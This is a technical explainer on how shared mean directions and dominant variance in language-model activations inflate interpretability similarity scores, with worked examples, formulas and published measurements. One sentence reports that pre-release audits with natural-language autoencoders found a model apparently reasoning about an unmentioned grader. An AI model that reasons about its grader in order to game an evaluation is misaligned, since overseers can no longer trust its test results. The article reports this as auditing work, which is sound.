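# How shared dominant directions in activations inflate interpretability similarity scores

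## Activations, similarity scores and what all inputs share

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes internally. A language model's internal computations produce vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and researchers want to know what information a given vector holds, such as whether the user is a teenager. Many methods for reading these vectors are scored by how close one vector lies to another. But vectors inside a language model tend to lie close together whatever text the model is processing, because they share a large average and vary mostly along a few directions. A method can therefore score well without capturing anything specific to the text.

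### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defined the residual stream as this running total, the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the same definition.

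Suppose a token's embedding is the two-dimensional vector (1, 0), the first layer adds (2, 1) and the second adds (0, 3). After the second layer, the residual stream holds their sum, (3, 4), which is the activation at that layer and token position. Real activations have hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. So if the layers add roughly the same thing for every input, every activation contains that common part. The size of the average activation over a large body of text (a corpus) indicates how big the common part is, and the direction of this average is called the mean direction.

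### Three ways to score closeness

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. It equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at a right angle, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are.

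Squared error adds up the squared differences between two vectors' corresponding coordinates. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 1 + 1 = 2. The vector (6, 8) is twice (3, 4), so their cosine is 1, but their squared error is 9 + 16 = 25.

Whether a squared error is large depends on how much the activations vary. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) accounts for this by dividing the method's squared error by the squared error of always predicting the mean, then subtracting the result from one. For example, the activations (10, 2) and (10, −2) have mean (10, 0), and predicting the mean gives a squared error of 4 for each. A method that returns (10, 1) and (10, −1) has a squared error of 1 for each, so its FVE is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A constant predictor returns the same vector for every input, so its output carries no information about the input. If that vector is the mean, its FVE is 0, but its cosine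 similarity with each of the two activations is 0.98.

### A shared coordinate, worked by hand

Consider a corpus of four inputs whose activations have three coordinates:

- A = (10, 1, 0)
- B = (10, 0, 1)
- C = (10, −1, 0)
- D = (10, 0, −1)

All the inputs have the same first coordinate and differ only in the other two. A and B have nothing in common there, since one has content only in the second coordinate and the other only in the third, yet their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. A and C have exactly opposite content, and their cosine is still 0.98. The cosine therefore varies only between 0.98 and 1 as content goes from opposite to identical.

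Centring means subtracting the corpus mean, here (10, 0, 0), from every activation before comparing. A becomes (0, 1, 0) and B becomes (0, 0, 1), so their cosine is now 0. The cosine of A and C is now −1. The mean has to come from a corpus, not from the pair being compared. Subtracting the mean of only A and B would leave two vectors pointing in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1 even though the inputs are unrelated.

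Anisotropy is an uneven spread of activations over directions. Following *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), researchers commonly measure it as the mean cosine between random pairs of activations, which is 0.99 in the corpus of four. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second measure, the length of the mean activation divided by the average length of the activations. This ratio approaches one when a shared direction dominates, and it is 0.995 in the same corpus.

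These values are roughly realistic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) lists random-pair cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 for six representative models. The range can be much wider, and *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) gives 0.491 to 0.997 for twelve small models. A raw cosine of 0.9 would therefore be far above chance in one model and below it in another.

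Ethayarajh showed how this can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a word's vectors, taken from many different sentences, have an average cosine of 0.95. If random words had an average cosine near 0, this would suggest that the word's vector barely depends on its sentence. But if random words averaged 0.99, it would suggest that the vector depends heavily on its sentence, because the word's vectors would be less alike than those of two random words.

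### Offset and dominant variance

The example shows one fault, a common offset that raises every cosine. The differences between cosines still come from the content, and A is closer to B than to C both before and after centring.

A few directions with very large variance can distort similarity scores even when the activations have no shared offset. Suppose a corpus consists of equal parts (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The mean is (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. The average cosine of random pairs is also 0, so it doesn't show that one coordinate dominates. The cosine of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98, and that of (10, 1) and (−10, 1) is −0.98, so the first coordinate almost entirely determines which pairs look similar. It dominates FVE too. A method that recovers the first coordinate and always returns 0 for the second explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99 per cent, while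 missing one of the two things the activations encode.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) distinguished two ways a single coordinate can affect cosine similarity in language models. A coordinate with a large but constant value pushes the average cosine towards 1, while the other coordinates determine how the cosine varies. A coordinate with a mean near zero and a huge variance drives that variation without contributing to the average. They called the few coordinates that dominate similarity scores "rogue dimensions", and in the models they tested, these had both a mean far from zero and a disproportionately high variance. Holmström and colleagues likewise name two risks, that similarity between any two vectors is inflated and that meaningful variation is confined to a few directions.

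It is odd for single coordinates to stand out, because layers read from and write to the residual stream through arbitrary linear maps, and one would expect these to spread a strong signal over many coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated a report of coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than in any other, and tentatively attributed them to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. When they trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers' own computations, it performed just as well, and the outlying coordinates disappeared from the stream but remained in the layers' own coordinate system. A rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, so a direction can dominate the similarity scores without lining up with any one coordinate.

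### Four tools and the scores behind them

A probe is a simple classifier or regression model trained to read a property, such as sentiment or part of speech, from activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation by learned weights and adds a constant, and it is scored on how accurately it predicts the property. The constant can absorb an offset shared by all activations, so the offset affects accuracy less than it affects cosine similarity. But the offset can affect results again when researchers measure the cosine similarity between the probe's weights and another direction meant to represent the same concept.

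A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimises squared error plus a penalty for using many directions at once, and researchers often report reconstruction quality as FVE. Barez and colleagues also list a test of whether the model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

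That training doesn't reward directions that a person can understand, so researchers have to label them afterwards. A scored explanation is a label consisting of a sentence that describes when one direction or neuron becomes active, together with a measure of how good the sentence is. Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, describe the usual procedure, in which a language model uses the sentence to predict the activation in new contexts. The score measures how well the predicted values agree with the actual ones, often as a correlation.

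A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary text in place of an SAE's dictionary. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a written description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains the pair to minimise squared error on activations scaled to length one, and reports FVE, where predicting the mean activation every time would score zero. Anthropic's plain summary of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, describes the score as how similar the reconstructed activation is to the original.

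That score now matters a good deal. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, write that NLAs are commonly used to audit models before release. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, researchers used them to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

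Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, which a false description can also do. Their objection would apply even if the scores were not inflated. If they are inflated, a high score may not even show that the description picks out this particular activation, because it could reflect what activations have in common.

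### Separating a score from its floor

Suppose reconstructed activations have an average cosine of 0.99 with the originals. In the corpus of A, B, C and D, the constant answer (10, 0, 0) scores higher, at 0.995 for every input. Such a figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it reflects instance-specific information, meaning information about the particular input rather than inputs in general. Centring, whitening and shuffled pairs can each partly separate the two.

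Centring is meant to show how much agreement is left after the common offset is removed, but it can make some results worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's activations for 169 demographic cells, such as combinations of age and party, with survey data. The offset was large, since the mean activation was 0.95 times as long as individual activations were on average. Removing it raised the overall correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of cell tested, which were the comparisons the work depended on.

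Whitening linearly transforms activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It is meant to show whether agreement extends beyond the dominant directions. Timkey and van Schijndel used standardisation, a simpler method that centres the activations and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This is enough for the corpus of (±10, ±1), where all four vectors become (±1, ±1) and both coordinates count equally. It fails if the dominant direction is diagonal. In a corpus of (11, 9), (9, 11) and their negatives, both coordinates have the same variance, so standardising leaves the cosine of the first two vectors at 0.98, while whitening reduces it to 0. However, whitening also gives directions with very little variance, which may hold mostly noise, the same weight as all the others.

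Evening out the variance does not always lower a similarity score. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) compares models trained on astronomical data. It reports that removing the five directions of largest variance raised a score based on shared nearest neighbours to 128 per cent of its baseline, but lowered two measures of overall geometric similarity.

The shuffled-pair control leaves the activations unchanged and recomputes the score after pairing each output with another input's activation. It is meant to measure the method's floor, the score it would get for the wrong inputs. In the corpus of four, a perfect reconstruction has a cosine of 1 with the right activation and an average of 0.987 with the wrong ones. The constant predictor gets 0.995 either way. The two raw scores differ by 0.005, but shuffling lowers only the perfect reconstruction's score. The floor is not always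 this high. In the astronomy comparison, shuffling reduced the nearest-neighbour score to about zero, so a shared offset cannot explain that score.

The score also depends on which mismatched vector is used for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) looks at attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. It takes the cosine between a head's output at a token and the vector the head computed from that same token, then subtracts the cosine between that output and the vector from a randomly drawn earlier token. Both tokens come from the same text, so the subtracted cosine includes similarity due to shared topic or style as well as similarity common to all inputs. If the second vector came from an unrelated text, similarity due to topic and style would stay in the score.

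## Theory: how much score a shared direction gives for free

The average similarity between two unrelated activations depends only on the length of the mean activation. The calculation is simplest when every activation has length one, as in the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Assuming this doesn't change cosine similarity, which does not depend on length.

### Random pairs and the best constant answer

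Suppose a researcher draws two activations, x and y, independently from a corpus in which every activation has length one. Their cosine is then x·y, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For independent draws, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. If m is the corpus mean, the products in coordinate i therefore average mᵢ², and adding up all d coordinates gives

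average cosine of random pairs = m₁² + m₂² + … + m_d² = |m|² = ρ

Here |m| is the length of the mean, and ρ (rho) is the result. The equation is exact for any number of coordinates and any distribution of activations, but it requires independence. Pairs of tokens from the same text usually average above ρ.

We use ρ = 0.64 as a running example, so the mean has length 0.8. This value is realistic, since Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.640 between random pairs in layer 11 of GPT-2. They also split the average by coordinate, as in the sum above, and found that three of the 768 coordinates each contributed a little over a quarter of it.

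A predictor that always outputs the same unit vector c has an average cosine of c·m with the activations. This is largest when c points along the mean m, where it equals |m|, or √ρ. In the example, the best constant predictor scores 0.80, while a real activation taken from the wrong input scores 0.64. The constant scores higher because it points along the mean, while each real activation deviates from the mean in its own way.

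*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports the mean-norm ratio alongside the random-pair cosine, ρ. When all activations have length one, the mean-norm ratio equals √ρ, which is the score of the best constant predictor. In the corpus of A, B, C and D, the ratio was 0.995 and the random-pair cosine was 0.99.

### Variance explained, with and without the mean

The squared distance between an activation and the mean is 1 − 2x·m + |m|². Since x·m averages ρ, this distance averages 1 − ρ, or 0.36 in the example. That is the variance of the corpus, and FVE compares a method's error with it. Writing x̂ for the reconstruction of x,

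FVE = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − m|²)

Some researchers divide by the average of |x|² instead, without subtracting the mean. The difference is large for a method that always returns m. Its error is 0.36, so its FVE is 1 − 0.36/0.36 = 0, but its uncentred score is 1 − 0.36/1 = 0.64, which is ρ again. The name of a score may not reveal which formula lies behind it. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) follows custom in calling the uncentred quantity "explained variance", and explains that it is really the fraction of the activations' squared length that the reconstruction recovers. An uncentred score U converts to FVE as follows:

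FVE = 1 − (1 − U) / (1 − ρ)

An uncentred score of 0.90 corresponds to an FVE of 0.72 when ρ is 0.64 and −9 when ρ is 0.99. If activations differ in length, ρ in this formula becomes |m|² divided by the average of |x|².

A few tokens with unusually long activations can also dominate the result. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* describes massive activations ten to a hundred times as long as any other token's. Fewer than one token in a thousand had them, but at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B these tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error, and the reported scores exclude them. Scaling every activation to length one also removes their extra weight.

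A reconstruction can have a high cosine but a much lower FVE. A reconstruction of length one with a cosine of 0.90 has a squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.90 = 0.20, so its FVE is 1 − 0.20/0.36 = 0.44. A length-one reconstruction needs a cosine of 0.82 to reach an FVE of 0. The best length-one constant has a cosine of 0.80 and an FVE of −0.11, because it points the same way as the mean but is too long. As *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) notes, FVE penalises errors of magnitude as well as direction. Shrinking the reconstruction with cosine 0.90 to a length of 0.9 lowers its squared error to 0.19 and raises its FVE to 0.47.

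FVE has no lower limit. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) states that FVE is negative when the squared error exceeds the variance of the data. Even perfect reconstructions have a negative FVE when a researcher pairs them with the wrong inputs. The squared distance between two independent activations averages 2 − 2ρ = 0.72, twice the variance, so the FVE is 1 − 0.72/0.36 = −1. This result holds for every value of ρ and for activations of unequal length.

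Fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures error relative to always predicting the mean activation, so an offset shared by all activations cannot inflate it. This applies to the FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for NLAs.

### Which floor to subtract

Subtracting the random-pair average of 0.64 from a cosine does not fully remove the free score, because the constant predictor still gets 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16. The random-pair average is what an uninformative method scores if its outputs vary as much as real activations do, and the constant predictor's outputs do not vary.

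Shuffling the method's own outputs gives a better floor. The constant predictor scores 0.80 before and after the shuffle, so subtracting this floor leaves zero. In general, if a method's outputs have length one and average to m̂, its floor is m̂·m. The closer the outputs are to the mean direction, the higher the floor.

Subtraction alone leaves scores on different scales, since a perfect method would get 0.36 in this example and 0.01 in a model with ρ = 0.99. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, therefore divides by the room above the floor:

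normalised score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The normalised score is 0 at the floor and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto takes the floor from mismatched reconstructions and uses cosines of centred vectors, but the formula also works for raw cosines. Dividing makes the choice of floor matter more. With the random-pair floor, the constant predictor's normalised score is 0.16/0.36 = 0.44, which rises towards 0.5 as ρ approaches 1.

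The table gives the scores for ρ = 0.64. The scores in the last three rows hold if the outputs have unit length and the same average as the activations.

| Output | Cosine | Normalised, random-pair floor | Normalised, own floor | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus mean | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean direction, length one | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Reconstruction with cosine 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
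| Perfect reconstruction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect reconstruction, wrong input | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the third row, a normalised score of 0.72 and an FVE of 0.44 describe the same reconstruction. Under the assumptions of the table, FVE is twice the normalised score minus one. The two scales agree at 1, but the normalised score is 0 for an output from the wrong input, while FVE is 0 for the mean. Comparing one paper's normalised cosine with another paper's FVE would therefore make the first method look better than it is.

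Researchers can also compute the FVE on shuffled pairs of activations and outputs. If the outputs have the right average, the shuffled FVE is minus the variance of the outputs divided by the variance of the activations. It is −1 for a method whose outputs vary as much as the activations, and 0 for one that always returns the mean. A shuffled FVE close to 0 therefore indicates that the outputs hardly vary. The gap between the matched and shuffled values depends only on how much outputs and activations vary together. It cannot replace the FVE, because a method can widen the gap by exaggerating every deviation from the mean.

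The normalised score also assumes that a score of 1 is attainable. *Beyond Token Scale* uses a task where 1 may be unattainable, because the SAE must predict a neighbouring passage as well as reconstruct the one it receives. The paper divides the SAE's FVE by that of a reference method with the same inputs and targets, which corrects for the task's difficulty.

### Variance that centring leaves in place

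Centring almost guarantees that the average cosine of random pairs is close to zero. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after centring on their own mean, the average cosine between different vectors is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the vectors encode. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. That squared length equals the K squared lengths plus all the dot products between different vectors, so the dot products must cancel the squared lengths. In the corpus of A, B, C and D, centring gives a cosine of −1 for two of the six pairs and 0 for the other four, an average of −1/3.

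An average cosine near zero is therefore no evidence that centred activations spread evenly over directions. *IsoScore* (2021) and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) criticise the random-pair cosine for this reason. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centring lowered the mean cosine between cluster centres in the small model Pythia-160M from 0.362 to 0.002. It describes 0.002 as consistent with an even spread, but centring would also produce a value near zero if the spread were uneven. The uncentred value of 0.362 is more useful because it shows how much the offset could add to a stability score based on raw cosines.

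A measure of spread has to use the variances themselves. The principal components v₁, v₂, … of a corpus are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these directions. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) measures anisotropy as λ₁ divided by the sum of all the variances, and compares this with the average cosine. The participation ratio, as *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) defines it, uses the whole list:

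participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

With d directions, the participation ratio is 1 when a single direction carries all the variance and d when all directions carry the same amount. If one of 100 directions carries 59 per cent of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the ratio is 2.9.

The participation ratio also determines how large cosines become by chance. For centred vectors of equal length, the squared cosine of random pairs averages one divided by the participation ratio. The square root of that average gives the typical size of an unrelated pair's cosine, which is 0.10 with 100 directions of equal variance but 0.59 with a participation ratio of 2.9. Centring makes positive and negative cosines cancel on average, but individual cosines can still be large. The participation ratio has to be calculated from the variances of centred activations.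 Without centring, the offset counts as one more dominant direction, and with ρ = 0.64 the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/0.64², or about 2.4, however many directions the content spans.

Dominant variance affects FVE just as directly. If one coordinate holds 59 per cent of the variance, a method that reproduces it and returns the mean for every other coordinate has an FVE of 0.59. Larger shares exist, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along the first principal component in the middle layers of ten models. They split the unexplained fraction, 1 − FVE, into two parts. With w for the share of variance along the first component,

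unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along v₁) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

If a method reproduces the first component exactly, the first term is zero, and the unexplained fraction of the variance outside that component is the overall unexplained fraction divided by 1 − w. With w = 0.59, a method with an overall FVE of 0.80 misses 0.20/0.41, or 49 per cent, of the variance outside the first component. In Delisle and Tan's most extreme case, a set of SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but left 33.0 per cent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

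Large variance can also come from something meaningful, such as the topic of the text. If topic accounts for 70 per cent of the variance, a method that names the topic and returns that topic's average activation has an FVE of 0.70, even though it cannot distinguish two texts on the same topic. With ρ = 0.64, the total variance is 0.36, of which 0.252 is between topics and 0.108 is within them. Two random activations from the same topic then have an average cosine of 0.64 + 0.252 = 0.892. If all the topic averages have the same length, the average cosine between an activation and its topic's average is √0.892, or about 0.94. As in the objection by Šekrst and Geld, a description could get every detail beyond the topic wrong and still score 0.70.

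### Shuffling within a topic

An ordinary shuffle still gives credit for naming the topic, because most of the wrong activations come from other topics. In the example, the topic-naming method has a floor of 0.68, so its normalised score is (0.94 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.81. The method returns the same vector for every input on a topic, so if the researcher shuffles only within topics, its floor rises to 0.94 and its normalised score falls to 0.

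FVE can also be computed within topics, as one minus the ratio of the method's error to the error of always predicting the topic's average. The latter error is the within-topic variance, which is 0.108 here. A method with an overall FVE of 0.80 has an error of 0.072, so its within-topic FVE is 1 − 0.072/0.108 = 0.33.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses a control of this kind. It tests whether activations reveal what the model DeepSeek V3 is computing while it processes filler text such as dots. The method turns the activations into a list of 50 tokens, and a second language model tries to infer the answer from the list. In the control, the second model instead received the list from another example with the same task and kind of filler. On one task, with 350 examples, this reduced its accuracy from 74.6 to 0.6 per cent. The task and the filler were the same in both conditions, so neither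 can explain the original accuracy. The control accuracy, or floor, rose to 4.3 per cent when the second model could make ten guesses, so a floor has to use the same scoring rule as the result it accompanies.

A researcher may need to hold token position fixed as well as topic. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in the first position of their texts had a mean cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens in other positions. If a shuffle mixes first tokens with later ones, a method can score above its floor by detecting which tokens come first. Shuffling only among tokens at the same position prevents this.

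The groups can also be too narrow. If a group contains near-copies of the same text, the wrong activations are almost identical to the right ones, so even a very good method scores barely above the floor. Topic is also real information about an input, so a method deserves some credit for recovering it. The score relative to a general shuffle includes that credit and the score relative to a within-topic shuffle excludes it, so the two together are more informative than either alone.

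A random shuffle leaves one output in its original place on average, however many outputs there are. This hardly matters with 10,000 inputs, but with four, an average of a quarter of the supposedly mismatched pairs are still correctly matched. Averaging over all mismatched pairs avoids the problem.

The other choice is whether to retrain the method. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026), a paper on self-driving systems, describes a control that shuffles the pairs without changing the vectors in either set, then retrains an SAE on the result. The SAE's training objective rewards similarity between paired vectors, so the control tests whether training could produce high similarity without any true correspondence. Recomputing a score without retraining instead gives the floor for one already trained method.

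### Retrieval among candidates

Retrieval measures how often a reconstruction is more similar to its original activation than to any other activation in a set of k candidates, rather than how similar the two are on average. This is a form of recall with a chance level of 1/k. A constant predictor ranks the candidates in the same order every time, so it scores exactly 1/k when each candidate serves as the original once.

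If each candidate has length one and equals the shared mean plus its own deviation, its cosine with the reconstruction is the sum of a mean term and a deviation term. The mean term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect their ranking.

Directions with large variance still affect the score, so the choice of candidates matters as much as the choice of wrong pairs in a shuffle. With 100 candidates, ten from each of ten topics, a method that recovers only the topic picks the original one time in ten, compared with one time in a hundred by chance. If all 100 candidates share a topic, the method does no better than chance.

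A reconstruction could also achieve high recall while missing most of the activation's content, because picking one candidate out of 100 takes fewer than seven bits of information. Unlike FVE, recall doesn't measure how much of the variation a method reproduces, only whether it distinguishes between inputs.

### Standardising, projecting out and whitening

Three corrections go further than centring by changing how much each direction counts. The table gives their formulas, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. Its entries hold when the researcher applies the same transformation to activations and reconstructions, and when linear probes are trained without a penalty on weight size.

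| Correction | Formula | Leaves unchanged | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | x − m | Squared error, FVE, participation ratio, probe accuracy | Cosine, uncentred variance explained |
| Standardisation | (xᵢ − mᵢ)/σᵢ in each coordinate | FVE within each coordinate, probe accuracy | Cosine, overall FVE, participation ratio |
| Projecting out | x − m, minus its components along v₁ to v_k | Squared error in the remaining directions | Cosine, overall FVE, participation ratio, sometimes probe accuracy |
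| Whitening | Component of x − m along each vⱼ, divided by √(λⱼ + ε) | FVE along each principal component, probe accuracy | Cosine, overall FVE, participation ratio |

A linear probe can undo centring, standardisation or whitening by adjusting its weights and constant, but it can't recover components that have been projected out, so its accuracy falls if the property lay along them. Timkey and van Schijndel describe a common version of projecting out that centres the activations and then removes the top d/100 components, where d is the number of coordinates. For a model with 768 coordinates, that is seven components.

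Whitening without ε makes all the variances equal, so the participation ratio rises to d. FVE then becomes the unweighted average of the FVEs along the separate components. The method that reproduced only the coordinate with 59 per cent of the variance had an FVE of 0.59. If the activations have 100 uncorrelated coordinates, whitening reduces this to 0.01.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applies whitening to WEAT, a test of bias in word vectors that compares how close two groups of words lie to two sets of attributes. It argues that dominant directions could exaggerate or hide a bias, depending on how the words lie relative to them. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues whiten before comparing two concept directions, one for correct reasoning and one for refusing harmful requests. Each direction is a difference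 between averages, so any shared offset has already cancelled and centring would change nothing. The variance is still uneven, and whitening evens it out.

Whitening can give noise much more weight. Suppose activations vary along three directions with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, and the third contains only noise. Before whitening, the noise makes up about 0.01 per cent of the variance. Whitening divides the first direction by ten and multiplies the third by ten, so the noise then makes up a third. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar case in the image model CLIP. For a collection of photographs of house numbers, the variance effectively occupied 9 of 512 directions. After whitening, the other directions made up 98 per cent of the vectors' squared length.

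The regularisation term ε limits this magnification. With ε = 0.1, the variances in the three-direction example become 0.999, 0.91 and 0.09, so the noise makes up about 5 per cent of the total. A much smaller ε only prevents division by almost zero. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses a relative variance floor of one millionth for standardisation and whitening, which would leave the noise in the example with nearly full weight. Whitening results can therefore depend on ε, and readers need its value to interpret them.

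Whitening also needs enough data. If a researcher estimates the whitening transformation from no more activations than there are coordinates and then applies it to those same activations, every pair typically has the same cosine. With 500 activations, 768 coordinates and no regularisation, that cosine is −1/499 regardless of the texts. Estimating the transformation from a separate, much larger sample avoids this.

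### Pearson correlation and the other kind of centring

Pearson correlation is also a cosine between centred vectors, but it centres each vector on the average of its own entries, which for a single activation are its coordinates. The entries of A = (10, 1, 0) and B = (10, 0, 1) both average 11/3. Subtracting 11/3 from every entry gives a cosine of 0.98, almost the same as the raw cosine of 0.99, whereas subtracting the corpus mean gave 0.

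The difference is just as large in a trained model. In the last layer of the language model XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found one coordinate with a mean of 180, while the other 767 averaged −0.084. The entries of a typical activation therefore average about 0.15. Pearson correlation subtracts only this 0.15 from the coordinate near 180, which leaves the offset almost intact, whereas centring on the corpus mean removes it.

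For scored explanations, Pearson correlation does remove the offset, because each vector has one entry per input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes scores that compare a neuron's activations over many inputs with how strongly a concept is present in each of those inputs. Pearson correlation subtracts the neuron's mean over the corpus, so adding a constant to all of the neuron's activations changes the cosine but not the correlation.

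*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) draws the same distinction for estimates of how many dimensions a set of responses occupies. Subtracting each neuron's average across stimuli gives a different estimate from subtracting each stimulus's average across neurons. Only the first subtraction removes the mean direction, so a paper that reports "centred" similarities has to specify which average it subtracted.

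## Measurements: how large the shared directions are in trained models

Researchers have measured the shared offset in trained models since 2019, usually as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations. They began measuring the variance later.

### From ELMo to GPT-2

Ethayarajh compared ELMo, a recurrent network without self-attention, with the 12-layer transformers BERT and GPT-2. He took text from public tests of sentence similarity and averaged the cosine similarity between 1,000 randomly sampled words in each layer. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Across the three models, the average was clearly near zero only in ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters and ignores the sentence.

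Because the averages differed so much between layers, Ethayarajh computed each layer's baseline, the average cosine similarity between random words, and subtracted it from the similarities measured there. One of these measurements compared each word's activation with the mean activation of its sentence. In ELMo and BERT the adjusted similarity stayed above 0.20 in all but one layer. In GPT-2 it was close to 0 in most layers, and Ethayarajh concluded that words in the same sentence are no more alike than random words. Without the adjustment, GPT-2's high raw similarities would have suggested that the words of a sentence converge on a common meaning.

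However, the two quantities in the subtraction are computed differently. The baseline averages cosines between pairs of words, while the sentence measure compares words with a mean that includes them. For n activations of equal length whose pairs have an average cosine of ρ, the average cosine with their own mean is √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ). Ten unrelated words with ρ = 0.6 would therefore score 0.80, or 0.20 after subtracting the baseline of 0.6. So the figures for ELMo and BERT are weaker evidence of a sentence effect than they seem. GPT-2's score is lower than the formula gives, possibly because the first token's activation is far longer than the others and dominates the sentence mean.

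Ethayarajh also measured how much of the variation in one word's activations a single direction could explain. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 11, the average was around 30 per cent, but a single direction also explained much of the variation among random words. After Ethayarajh subtracted the share for random words, less than 5 per cent remained in every layer of all three models.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

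In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the similarity came from all the coordinates or only a few. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(|u||v|), so they could average each term separately. For A = (10, 1, 0) and B = (10, 0, 1), the first coordinate contributes 100/101 and the other two contribute nothing. They ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, in sequences of 128, through four transformers whose activations have 768 coordinates, and sampled 500,000 token pairs. The table gives the two layers with the highest average cosine in each transformer. For contrast, it also includes Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give every word one fixed vector of 300 coordinates.

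| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
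| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 9.5% |

If all 768 coordinates contributed equally to the average cosine, each would supply 0.13 per cent of it. In XLNet's layer 11, one coordinate supplied 99.6 per cent, and the other 767 together contributed only 0.004 of the average of 0.981. The average in XLNet's first layer was only 0.022, so this similarity develops with depth. Timkey and van Schijndel also measured averages between 0.46 and 0.61 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, somewhat lower than Ethayarajh's. They used different text, and a baseline measured on one corpus may not be accurate for another.

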